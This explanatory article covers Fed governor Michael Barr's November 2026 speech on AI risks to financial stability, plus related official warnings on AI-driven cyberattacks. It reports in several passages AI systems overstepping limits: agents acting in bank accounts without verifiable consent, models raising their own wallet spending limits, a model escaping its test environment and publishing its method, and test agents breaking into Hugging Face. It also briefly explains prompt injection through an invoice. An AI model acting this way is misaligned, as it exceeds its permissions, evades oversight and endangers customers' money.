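# Michael Barr's November 2026 speech on artificial intelligence and financial stability

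## The speech, the speaker and the setting

On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed, the country's central bank), gave a speech in Milan about how artificial intelligence could disrupt the financial system. He spoke at the Association for Computing Machinery's seventh International Conference on AI in Finance, a research meeting that draws computer scientists and people from banks and trading firms. Barr warned about AI agents that could speed up bank runs, trading models that could act alike or manipulate prices, cyberattacks, and the debt financing new data centers. He did not comment on interest rates or the economic outlook, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

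Three days before Barr's speech, the Fed published its Financial Stability Report, a regular survey of weaknesses in the US financial system. AI topped the list of worries that outside contacts named in it. A few hours after the speech, Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh was due to open a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Reuters said the conference was about what AI means for productivity, jobs and the wider economy, and that AI developers, business leaders and academics would attend.

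### What a governor can decide

The Fed's Board of Governors has seven seats. The president nominates each governor, the Senate confirms them, and a full term lasts 14 years. Barr is a law professor who, as a Treasury official, helped design the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. President Biden appointed him to the Board, which he joined in July 2022 as Vice Chair for Supervision, a post that Dodd-Frank created. Its holder recommends rules for banks to the rest of the Board and oversees the Fed's bank examinations.

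In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Barr announced that he would step down as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision by 28 February, or sooner if the Senate confirmed a successor. He cited the risk of a dispute over the position, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). He kept his seat as a governor, which has a term running to 2032. Because nobody expected another vacancy on the Board before 2026, this meant Trump would probably have to promote a sitting governor. He chose Michelle Bowman, who had openly criticized some of Barr's policies, and she took over in June 2025.

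Barr once ran the Fed's bank supervision. When he spoke in Milan, he had one of seven votes on the Fed's rules and, as a member of the Federal Open Market Committee, one of 12 votes on interest rates. A governor can dissent, explain the dissent in public and try to persuade colleagues, but cannot issue a rule alone or send examiners into a bank to look at how it handles AI agents. The speech did not require banks to do anything.

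Fed governors write their own speeches and speak for themselves, so Barr's speech was not a statement of Fed policy. In the first footnote to *AI and Central Banking* (2025), a speech he gave in Singapore a year earlier, he included the usual disclaimer that his views are his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues on the Board or the rate-setting committee. The authority of his warnings depends on his experience as a supervisor and any evidence he offers for them.

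### Four terms

*Financial stability* is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working when a shock hits them. A financial system can be stable even when share prices drop by a fifth and a badly run lender closes, as long as companies can still borrow, wages still arrive and sellers can still find buyers. *Systemic risk* is the risk that trouble in one place spreads until the financial system stops working.

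A *bank run* happens when many depositors withdraw at once, each fearing that the bank will run out of money. Banks are exposed to runs because they lend out most of their deposits for years at a time, while many depositors can withdraw on any day. Fear can therefore be enough to make a bank fail even when its loans are good. To pay everyone who is withdrawing, the bank has to sell loans and bonds quickly at a loss, which gives depositors good reason to fear that it will run out of money.

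An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as moving money, as well as to answer questions. A chatbot can tell a customer that another bank pays more on savings, while an agent with access to the customer's account can open an account there and transfer the balance.

To see how a local loss becomes systemic, suppose a property developer defaults and a regional bank loses $200 million. At this point the loss is a problem for the bank's shareholders. Then some large depositors hear about it and withdraw $3 billion in a day, and the bank sells bonds to pay them. The sale pushes down the price of those bonds, which dozens of other banks also own. Depositors at those banks notice that the bonds their banks hold have lost value, and some start withdrawing too. The banks hold on to their cash and stop making new loans. A few weeks later, a healthy company with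 no connection to the developer cannot borrow enough to pay its staff.

Versions of this chain of events happened long before AI existed. Barr asked whether AI could set one off more easily or leave less time to interrupt it.

### The survey behind the 87% figure

Many reports on the speech quoted the Financial Stability Report of 13 November's finding that 87% of the contacts the Fed surveyed had named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The share had been 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026).

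The survey is a small part of the report, which is mostly the Fed staff's own assessment of high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing within the financial sector, and the risk that banks and funds suddenly lose the money they rely on. The November findings were mixed, according to 樊's (2026) summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. Staff considered the banking system sound and resilient overall and rated funding risks as moderate, but they reported that hedge funds' borrowing had reached its highest level since the data began in 2013. The report also discusses AI companies' borrowing and share prices at some length.

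For the survey, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask people at securities dealers, investment funds, research and advisory firms and universities what they see as the main risks in the near term. It is a small group, usually about two dozen people. The published percentages give a good idea of how small. The Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞, in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, listed five of them, and 23 is the smallest number of respondents that could produce all five. (The next number that works is 46.)

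| Risk named | Share of contacts | People, if 23 answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87% | 20 |
| Broad fall in the price of risky assets | 52% | 12 |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 43% | 10 |
| Sustainability of government debt | 43% | 10 |

In a panel of 23, each person accounts for more than four percentage points. If the spring panel was about the same size, the rise from 50% to 87% amounts to eight or nine people. That is still a large shift for such a group, and it probably reflects a real change in what people in finance were talking about, but it shouldn't be read as a poll of the whole industry.

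A more basic problem with treating the figure as a measure of danger is that it only gives the percentage of respondents who mentioned each risk, and each respondent could name several. It does not estimate how likely the event is or how much harm it would do, and a serious danger that no respondent thought of would score zero. 樊 reports that respondents expected the gravest consequences from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt, each of which fewer than half of them had named.

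"AI" is also a broad category. The contacts who named it had in mind cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI projects, and the possibility that disappointing AI profits would drag down the whole stock market. Someone afraid of hackers and someone afraid of a stock market crash both count toward the 87%, though they fear different events and would want different responses. The categories overlap too, since the results separately list cyberattacks and a broad fall in asset prices, which is roughly what would follow if AI profits disappointed.

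The survey answers date from September and October. 信報財經新聞 points out that this was before the latest turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and the results of the US midterm elections, so the mood may have changed again by the time Barr spoke. The survey is decent evidence that people in finance were thinking about his subject, but it doesn't show whether his particular warnings are right.

### Barr's speeches on AI

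Barr opened *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Milan speech, by calling it his fourth in the past year devoted exclusively to AI. These four fit that description best:

- **Singapore, 11 November 2025.** At the Singapore Fintech Festival, Barr spoke about AI and central banking. He argued that AI could change the economy gradually or very quickly, that financial firms were adopting it fast and needed to manage the risks, and that central banks had to keep up by using it themselves.
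- **New York, 17 February 2026.** This speech set out scenarios for how AI could affect the economy, and workers in particular.
- **New Haven, 12 November 2026.** Barr spoke at Yale University on AI and inequality, four days before Milan. Newsroom America's *Fed Governor Barr to Discuss Artificial Intelligence and Inequality at Yale* (2026) carried the Fed's announcement.
- **Milan, 16 November 2026.** The subject was financial stability.

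The New York speech is a fairly safe inclusion, since Barr began the Yale speech, *Artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), by recalling one from earlier in the year in which he had explored AI scenarios. The Singapore speech is less certain because he gave it a year and five days before the Milan speech, so it counts only if he meant "the past year" loosely. If he meant it strictly, the missing speech could be the source of a piece on AI and financial inclusion that appeared under his name in World Commerce Review by July 2026. There he warned that AI could greatly narrow or greatly widen economic inequality in the United States, depending on policy.

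Barr also discussed AI in two other 2026 speeches that were mainly about other subjects. In May he spoke about how banks measure the financial health of vulnerable customers. Roland (2026), in *US banks using AI to varying degrees to help vulnerable customers*, quoted him as saying that AI had been "central to the acceleration recently" in that work. On 29 September he spoke in Detroit about economic conditions and monetary policy (Barr, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *Barr*, an article for the trade paper American Banker, reported him as saying that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare for one.

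Barr had spoken about AI well before the November 2026 speech. On 18 February 2025, with ten days left as the Fed's head of supervision, he presented two scenarios for AI's future in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. That spring he spoke about AI and financial technology companies in San Francisco, and about AI and jobs in Reykjavík. Other Fed governors were speaking about AI too. In Singapore, Barr counted at least seven speeches by governors in the previous year with "AI" in the title, and he traced the Fed's interest back to 1997, when Governor Susan Phillips mentioned the use of AI in consumer loan decisions.

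Barr returned to the two scenarios in his Singapore speech. In the first, companies adopt generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) step by step, and it helps people do their existing jobs. In the second, it transforms work and creates new kinds of company. Barr said it was difficult to predict which would happen, or whether the outcome would fall somewhere in between. He considered speed important in either case because workers and firms can adjust to gradual change, but rapid change could cause serious disruption in the short term.

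Much of Barr's Singapore speech was about the Fed's own use of AI, including tools that translate old computer code into newer languages and write tests for it. He said the results so far were faster delivery and better quality. He thought central banks were naturally cautious about anything new but should not wait to adopt AI.

Barr spent only a few sentences on financial stability in Singapore. He said that trading algorithms built to maximize profit might end up colluding, manipulating the market or causing large price swings, possibly even systemic risk. He also said that AI developers still struggled to make their models precise, explainable and replicable enough for core financial work. He repeated both points in Milan a year later, in nearly the same words, judging by the passages Reuters quotes. He said much more there about AI agents, which he had mentioned only in passing in Singapore,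 as something large institutions were exploring for use in their financial models.

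## What Barr argued

Barr expects AI to benefit finance in the long run. In Milan he said it could widen access to financial services and make the industry more efficient, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). But he also said that AI in financial services "can only succeed long term with appropriate guardrails", as quoted in Charles's article for the news site Townhall, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026).

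Barr warned about six subjects, and he had much better support for some warnings than for others. Two of the claims below describe things that have already happened, and the rest describe things that could happen.

| Subject | Barr's claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | AI models could lead traders to act alike, and self-learning programs could manipulate markets | Possibility |
| Customer accounts | AI agents are trying to act in retail accounts, and banks cannot verify them | Reports from major banks |
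| Deposits | AI agents could speed up withdrawals in a period of stress | Possibility |
| Cyber risk | Attackers using AI, or rogue AI agents, could exploit weaknesses in the financial system | Possibility |
| Consumer lending | AI could reinforce bias | Possibility |
| AI financing | AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets exceed $3 trillion | Dollar figure |
| AI financing | Complex deals could make it hard to see who bears the losses | Possibility |

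### Trading

Barr worried that traders might rely on a small number of AI models. Because these models were trained on overlapping data, he said, their users could respond to new information in similar ways.

Suppose 40 funds each use one of three models to interpret economic news. Inflation comes out higher than forecasters expected, all three models classify this as bad for long-term bonds, and the 40 funds try to sell within the same minute. The price falls much further than it would have if half the funds had bought instead. This is an example of *herding*, in which many traders make the same trade at the same time because they copy one another or rely on similar signals or models.

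Barr also said that models could err at the same time, because of a shared flaw or manipulated inputs, and disrupt markets more broadly. For example, a fraudster might plant a false news story, wait for the models to react and profit from the price move.

According to EconoTimes, Barr qualified the claim by saying that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, in which the software places orders itself. A crash caused by such programs interacting with each other is therefore a forecast, and it depends on firms giving them far more freedom than they had in November 2026.

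The caveat doesn't remove the whole worry, because a person who asks an AI model what the inflation figure means and then places the order by hand can still join the herd, only more slowly. The caveat also doesn't apply to every kind of AI. Reuters reported Barr's warning that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets, and a program that learns to trade by trial and error need not be generative AI. He listed collusion among the dangers. In *algorithmic collusion*, trading or pricing programs learn to hold back from competing, without being told to and without communicating.

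### Agents in customer accounts

Barr's strongest evidence about AI agents came from banks. "New risks continue to surface," he said, citing major banks that had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not "verify authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions", in the words Charles quotes.

An agent can pass some of those checks and fail others. Authenticity means that the agent is the one it presents itself as, rather than a thief's program imitating it. Consent means that the customer gave the agent permission to act. Alignment with instructions means that the particular action is what the customer wanted. A customer might give a genuine agent permission to pay household bills and then discover that it had tried to move her savings to another bank. That agent would be authentic but would fail the alignment check, and whether she had consented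 would depend on how broadly she had worded the permission.

Barr said only that the banks could not tell whether the agents had permission. Some of those agents may have belonged to customers who had willingly handed over their passwords. Some coverage went further and described the agents as unauthorized. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, said the banks had found agents that attempted unauthorized operations, and Charles's headline said AI was getting into accounts without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), a blog post, drew this distinction well and added that an attempted action is not a completed transfer.

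Of Barr's claims about agents, this one comes closest to an observed fact, though he was passing on what banks had reported. He did not name the banks or say how many accounts there were. The reports are good evidence that the problem exists at more than one large bank, but they don't show how common it is or whether any customer lost money.

### Faster withdrawals

Barr's best-known warning was that AI agents could speed up bank runs until they unfold in minutes. He presented this only as a possibility and did not describe a run that agents had caused. Agents "may accelerate deposit outflows during stress periods", he said, and they could detect a reason to move money and act on it at once, potentially leaving banks and regulators too little time to respond.

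Barr said agents could react to "yield differentials or stability signals". A yield differential is a gap between what two banks pay on savings. A stability signal is a sign that a bank may be in trouble, such as a sharp drop in its share price. An agent seeking a better rate could therefore take money out of a bank that nobody expects to fail. That would not be a bank run in the usual sense, but if enough agents did it on the same day, the bank would have to find the cash. Other depositors might then wonder why it was short of cash.

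The banks' reports of unverified agents are only partial evidence for the fast runs Barr described. They show that agents are trying to access customers' accounts, which a run by agents would require, but not how many depositors use agents or whether those agents would all withdraw money at once. Such a run could also happen without rogue agents. Reuters reported that even legitimate agents, acting quickly for customers who had authorized them, could overwhelm traditional safeguards. A bank that verified every agent could therefore still face very fast withdrawals.

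### Cyberattacks, lending and AI debt

Barr pointed to cyber risks from attackers who use AI and from rogue AI agents that exploit weaknesses in the financial system without a human directing them.

Barr spoke briefly about consumer lending, saying, "We need to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending." A lending model learns from past loans. If loan officers once turned down good applicants from certain neighborhoods, the model can learn to give applicants from those neighborhoods lower scores, even without information about race. Barr had made the point more fully in February 2025, when he warned of bias in the training data and of incomplete or unrepresentative data, which can lead a model to wrong conclusions about people who rarely appear in it, according to RegReport's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025). This is mainly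 a question of fairness to borrowers. It is less closely connected to financial stability than his other warnings, because a lender can treat applicants unfairly for years without being in danger of failing.

Barr said AI companies' obligations outside their balance sheets had passed $3 trillion and were growing faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). These are commitments a company has made but does not yet list among its debts, such as a contract to rent an unfinished data center. Barr said they could magnify losses if the investments fell in value, and that complicated financing could make it harder for investors to tell who would bear those losses. He compared the borrowing with the telecom boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

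Mark (2026), in the investment blog post *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads*, also writes that Barr put the debt of the seven largest AI companies at more than $800 billion. If that figure is right, their off-balance-sheet commitments are almost four times the debt on their balance sheets. The $3.8 trillion in the headline is the sum of the two, so it is a poor measure of how much AI companies have borrowed. A company that has promised to rent a building for 15 years owes the rent as it falls due and may get a usable building in return, while a company that has borrowed the same sum has already received the money and must repay it.

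### What AI developers struggle with

Besides these particular dangers, Barr repeated a general point about the technology that he had made in Singapore. According to Reuters, he said in Milan that developers struggle to ensure that their models are "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He was describing a current difficulty, not proposing a standard to write into rules.

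The difficulty comes largely from how language models work. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. It learns which continuations are likely from an enormous amount of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. This makes it very flexible, which is a problem in jobs where a bank needs to know exactly what its software will do.

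A bank controls ordinary software by writing rules into it, such as a line of code that blocks transfers above $10,000. Nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line, and developers can test a model in thousands of situations and still not know what it will do in the next one. The model also receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice, such as "pay this other account instead", can change what the model does. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle without human permission. Charles does not attribute this to Barr and gives no details of the test, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

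Interest on a $1.25 million loan at 5.35% for 47 days is $8,730.90 if the contract uses a 360-day year and $8,611.30 if it uses a 365-day year. A language model working without tools generates the answer the same way it generates a sentence, and a slightly wrong number looks as convincing as the right one. Current models get far more of these calculations right than models did a few years ago, and developers often let them use a calculator. But the model still has to use the year length specified in the contract. If it uses the other one, the interest will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

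A close paraphrase is usually good enough in ordinary writing, but often not in law. For example, a US lender that turns down an applicant has to give the specific main reasons, and cannot simply say that he fell short of its internal standards. A language model could easily write a courteous, fluent letter that says just that. It may also mix rules from two different states or rely on an outdated version of a rule, because its training text contained all of them.

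**Explainable.** The same lender has to know why its model turned the applicant down. A language model computes its output through billions of small calculations, and no single one corresponds to a reason like "too much credit card debt". The lender can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is more generated text, which may sound sensible without describing what produced the decision.

To check a decision, an auditor needs to replicate it by running it again and getting the same result. Language models normally choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Turning the randomness off helps a good deal, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change a close choice, and the texts then diverge from that point. If a bank rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may also have replaced the model by the time the auditor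 arrives.

These are mostly requirements for one firm's model, and a market could be unstable even if every firm met them. A million savings agents could all follow their owners' instructions, get every sum right and be able to explain each transfer, but if those instructions were to leave a bank as soon as its share price dropped by 10%, they would all leave together. Replicability could even make this worse, since copies of a model that always give the same answer are more alike than copies that sometimes differ. Better-behaved models would help with the verification problem and with lending, but would do much less about herding and fast withdrawals.

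### How his view changed

In his February 2025 speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, Barr called his two scenarios for AI hypothetical, and he thought people were overrating what the technology would do in the short term, as Fitzgerald (2025) reported in *Top Fed official says AI’s short-term potential is overhyped*. But he also said that consumers had taken up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Fed’s Barr discusses generative AI’s potential impact on financial stability* (2025).

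Barr had already warned about trading. He said that once generative AI was everywhere, it could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk", and that agents told to maximize profit might converge on the same strategies, which could result in market manipulation. He advised financial institutions to recognize the technology's limits, decide where it belonged in each process and work out how to keep people involved.

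At a festival in Singapore in November 2025, Barr said more about how firms were using AI. According to Orrick (2025), he said that one in ten financial-sector job postings now mentioned AI skills. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace* reported that he saw benefits in using AI to analyze text, detect fraud and serve customers, but substantial risks in using it for credit decisions and trading. He had also become more worried about policy, and said on a panel at the festival that he feared the United States would "let that pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025).

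The biggest change in Milan was whose agents worried Barr. In February 2025 he was concerned with agents that traded for profit, and in Singapore with tools that large institutions were exploring. In Milan he was concerned with agents acting in the accounts of ordinary bank customers. His earlier advice is less useful here, because a bank can decide where AI belongs in its own processes and assign an employee to check it, but it has much less say over whether a customer gives an agent her password. The appeal of such an agent is also that she no longer has to make the transfer herself. That probably explains why his proposals in Milan were about checks at the point where an agent tries to act, such as asking for explicit consent to a specific action.

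Barr was also more specific about AI spending than he had been in Singapore a year earlier. There he warned that investment in AI might be running ahead of demand, according to Asianet Newsable, although he also took the wave of data center construction as a sign of confidence that large-scale use of AI was close. In 2026 he asked who would lose money if the investments disappointed, and he gave a dollar figure for the commitments involved.

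Barr's argument about trading had changed much less. He had already raised herding, manipulation and collusion in his 2025 speeches. Twenty-one months after he first warned that generative AI could make traders act alike, he still said its use for autonomous trading was not yet widespread. This doesn't refute the warning, which was about what would happen once the technology was in wide use. But the trading danger was still a prediction, whereas banks had begun to report unverified agents in customers' accounts, another danger he described in Milan.

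## The case for international action, with cyberattacks as the first concern

Cyberattacks were one of several dangers in Barr's speech, but they are the first concern of the officials who most want governments to act together on AI. Four of these officials made their case between April and August 2026. Sarah Breeden is the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Andrew Bailey is its governor and also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. Christine Lagarde is president of the European Central Bank (ECB), and Kristalina Georgieva heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

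They argue that one attack could stop many banks at once because banks all over the world run the same operating systems and rent computing power from the same few suppliers. AI raises this risk by helping attackers find and use flaws in that technology faster. A country that protected only its own banks would still depend on suppliers and banks abroad.

### Breeden's speech at Sintra

Breeden opened her speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026 by describing how quickly AI was improving. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that this length had doubled about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Tasks get a little over three times longer in a year at the earlier pace, and eight times longer at the later pace.

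Breeden's most immediate worry about financial stability was hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, had described the improvement in AI agents' hacking skills as a step change. She said the same tools make banks safer when defenders use them, so the immediate task was to keep defenders ahead.

She thought there was little time. A week earlier, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given a timeline of months rather than years. Anyone can download open models, and attackers can break their safeguards. These models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. On that estimate, criminals would have a model as good as the best closed one of April 2026 between August and December.

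A *patch* is an update that fixes a flaw in a program, but attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Releasing a patch therefore puts any bank that hasn't installed it in more danger. But installing patches in a hurry is risky too. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. AI makes this dilemma worse because it turns up more flaws to patch and helps attackers exploit each one sooner.

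In May the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had told financial firms how to prepare. They warned that AI might already be better at hacking than skilled practitioners in some areas, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. Breeden said that getting the basics right mattered more than ever, but that doing so gave only limited comfort. Technology suppliers, energy companies and telecoms networks also have to patch quickly, because a bank with perfect defences still can't make payments if its network is down.

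Breeden therefore wanted regulators to assume that some attacks will succeed and to ask how banks would recover. Deposit insurance lets customers get their money when a bank fails financially, and she asked whether there should be something comparable for a cyberattack. One bank might take over another's basic services, an idea she took from Ukraine's Power Banking programme of 2022. Regulators might also require important firms to keep a completely separate standby system, or to be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with none of the old software on them. She raised these as questions and did not say what they would cost.

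Breeden also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and an arm of the Bank for International Settlements were experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding. She expected the hard questions about payments by shopping agents to be how customers give consent and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. She also questioned whether rules that treat all technologies alike would remain sufficient, because a person can't realistically approve everything an agent does.

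Barr drew on the 2008 financial crisis to argue for international cooperation. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board only after that crisis showed how closely banks in different countries depended on one another. AI's effects could cross borders in the same way, through shared technology, global banks and the systems used to settle trades. "We shouldn't wait for a crisis to build the cooperation we need," Barr said.

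### From a software flaw to a bank run

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF staff note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that the main danger from AI is scale. Attackers mostly use familiar methods, but AI lets them hit many more targets within a short period. Hackers can steal from one bank without endangering any other, but targets that all use the same software or cloud company can fail together.

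Here is how such an attack might go, starting with a program that 70 banks in a dozen countries use to exchange payment files.

1. The company that makes the program discovers a serious flaw and sends its customers a patch.
2. Attackers get hold of the patch. They have an AI model compare it with the old version, locate the flaw and write code that exploits it, all in one afternoon.
3. Thirty of the banks are still testing the patch, because a bad update could stop their payments. The attackers enter all thirty that night and move from the payment program to the databases that hold customers' balances.
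4. For ten days they alter balances in small ways that nobody notices. Each night the banks' backups copy the altered figures. Then the attackers wipe the machines.
5. The thirty banks disconnect from the payment system. Other banks, whose own computers work perfectly, don't receive money they were counting on that day and have to find cash elsewhere. Some employers can't pay wages.
6. When the thirty banks come back, they can't say for certain what each customer had. Customers withdraw what they can. So do people at the other forty banks, who have read that their bank uses the same program.

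The usual remedies for a run work badly at this point because they depend on trustworthy records. A central bank lends to a bank that is short of cash but otherwise sound, and a deposit insurer pays customers the balances shown in the bank's records. This is why Breeden and Bailey emphasize rebuilding systems and data after an attack, and why a clean copy of the accounts, kept where an intruder can't reach it, could matter more than extra cash.

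The third step doesn't take long. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders needed 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network.

The UK government plans for an attack with a similar outcome. Its National Risk Register, a list of emergencies the country should prepare for, includes an attack that overwrites data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. In this scenario, which is a worst case for planners and not a forecast, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw money on a large scale, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.

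Real disruptions have stopped well short of the last step. Adrian and colleagues point to failures in the euro area's main payment system in February 2025 and in the Bank of England's in 2023. Both interrupted payments, but neither caused a run, and the CrowdStrike update didn't cause one either. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found only modest withdrawals after actual cyberattacks, at smaller US banks. But in the outages the records survived, and everyone could see that their money was still there once the systems came back. Nobody knows how depositors would behave if thirty banks couldn't establish what they owed.

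The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) gives two other reasons the danger was limited in the spring of 2026. Few people had access to the models that were best at hacking, and the specialized private software that banks use was harder to attack than open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly.

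### The evidence from Mythos

Much of the officials' alarm dates from 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme started with 12 founding partners, $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

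That week Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders about the model, according to CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Georgieva told CBS that the world could not yet protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. In Brussels in June, she said that models like Mythos could find flaws with a speed and scale "unthinkable until now", and that in the wrong hands this ability "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

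In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws that the makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Mythos scored 84% on a test of writing attacks against the Firefox browser, while the previous leading model scored 15%. In separate tests, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without help. These results are good evidence of skill, but they don't measure how often the model would get past a large bank's security staff.

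Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, other developers' models will probably gain the same ability as they improve, including those from developers who have no plan for restricting access.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This fits Breeden's worry better than Georgieva's, because Breeden was concerned about attackers exploiting known flaws before banks had installed the patch, while Georgieva emphasized finding flaws.

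AI has increased the number of known security flaws. By mid-November 2026, the year's count had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has hardly changed.

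Even if the share of flaws that attackers use stays steady, the number rises as more flaws are published. In a year with 100,000 flaws, 1.4% is 1,400, compared with around 700 in a year with half as many. Still, if AI had made every newly published flaw easy to attack, the share should have risen, and so far it hasn't. At the end of August, The Record likewise reported more patches from companies such as Microsoft but no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

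AI agents can also do damage that nobody asked for. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Mythos escaped its closed test environment, emailed a researcher and, without instructions, published details of its method on public websites. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so there is already a precedent for the rogue agents Barr mentioned.

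### Whether AI helps defenders more

Bailey and Breeden accept that AI is useful for defence. Banks already use it to spot intruders, detect fraud and decide which alarms to deal with first. Defenders also have some natural advantages. A company can check its software for flaws before selling it, with full access to the code, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, software should gradually get safer. On this view, the record number of flaws found in 2026 is partly good news, because programmers can only fix flaws that someone has found.

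After a flaw is found, someone still has to write and test a fix, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

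The 4% figure may make the problem look worse than it is. Some of the reports may have been recent, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But the figure also leaves out whether banks have installed the patches, and a flaw stays open at every bank that hasn't. AI can also help write fixes, but it is harder to see how it would let a bank replace part of its payment system during business hours without careful testing.

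Adrian and colleagues say that banks in poorer countries have less access to the best defensive models and rely more on small software companies, which tend to be slower to release patches. Many of the same programs run in rich and poor countries, so an attacker who learns of a flaw in a program used in New York can exploit it in Nairobi until the patch arrives there. AI may well favour defenders in the long run, but for now the backlog of unfixed flaws favours attackers who can work quickly.

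### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, less than three weeks after Barr's speech, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and would keep their methods secret, and they did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

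The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat either. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

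Banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. A payment order can carry a *digital signature*, a number that only someone with the sender's secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If attackers could forge signatures, a false order to pay $50 million would look exactly like a real one, even to a bank with no flaws in its own software. No public evidence shows that the new findings make this possible.

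The discovery adds a practical reason for cooperation. A bank can patch its own computers, but it can't change its signatures alone, because the receiving bank must be able to check them. Everyone on an international payment network has to agree on the new method and a date for the change. The announcement also showed how much depends on private decisions, since the two companies chose whom to tell first and how much to reveal.

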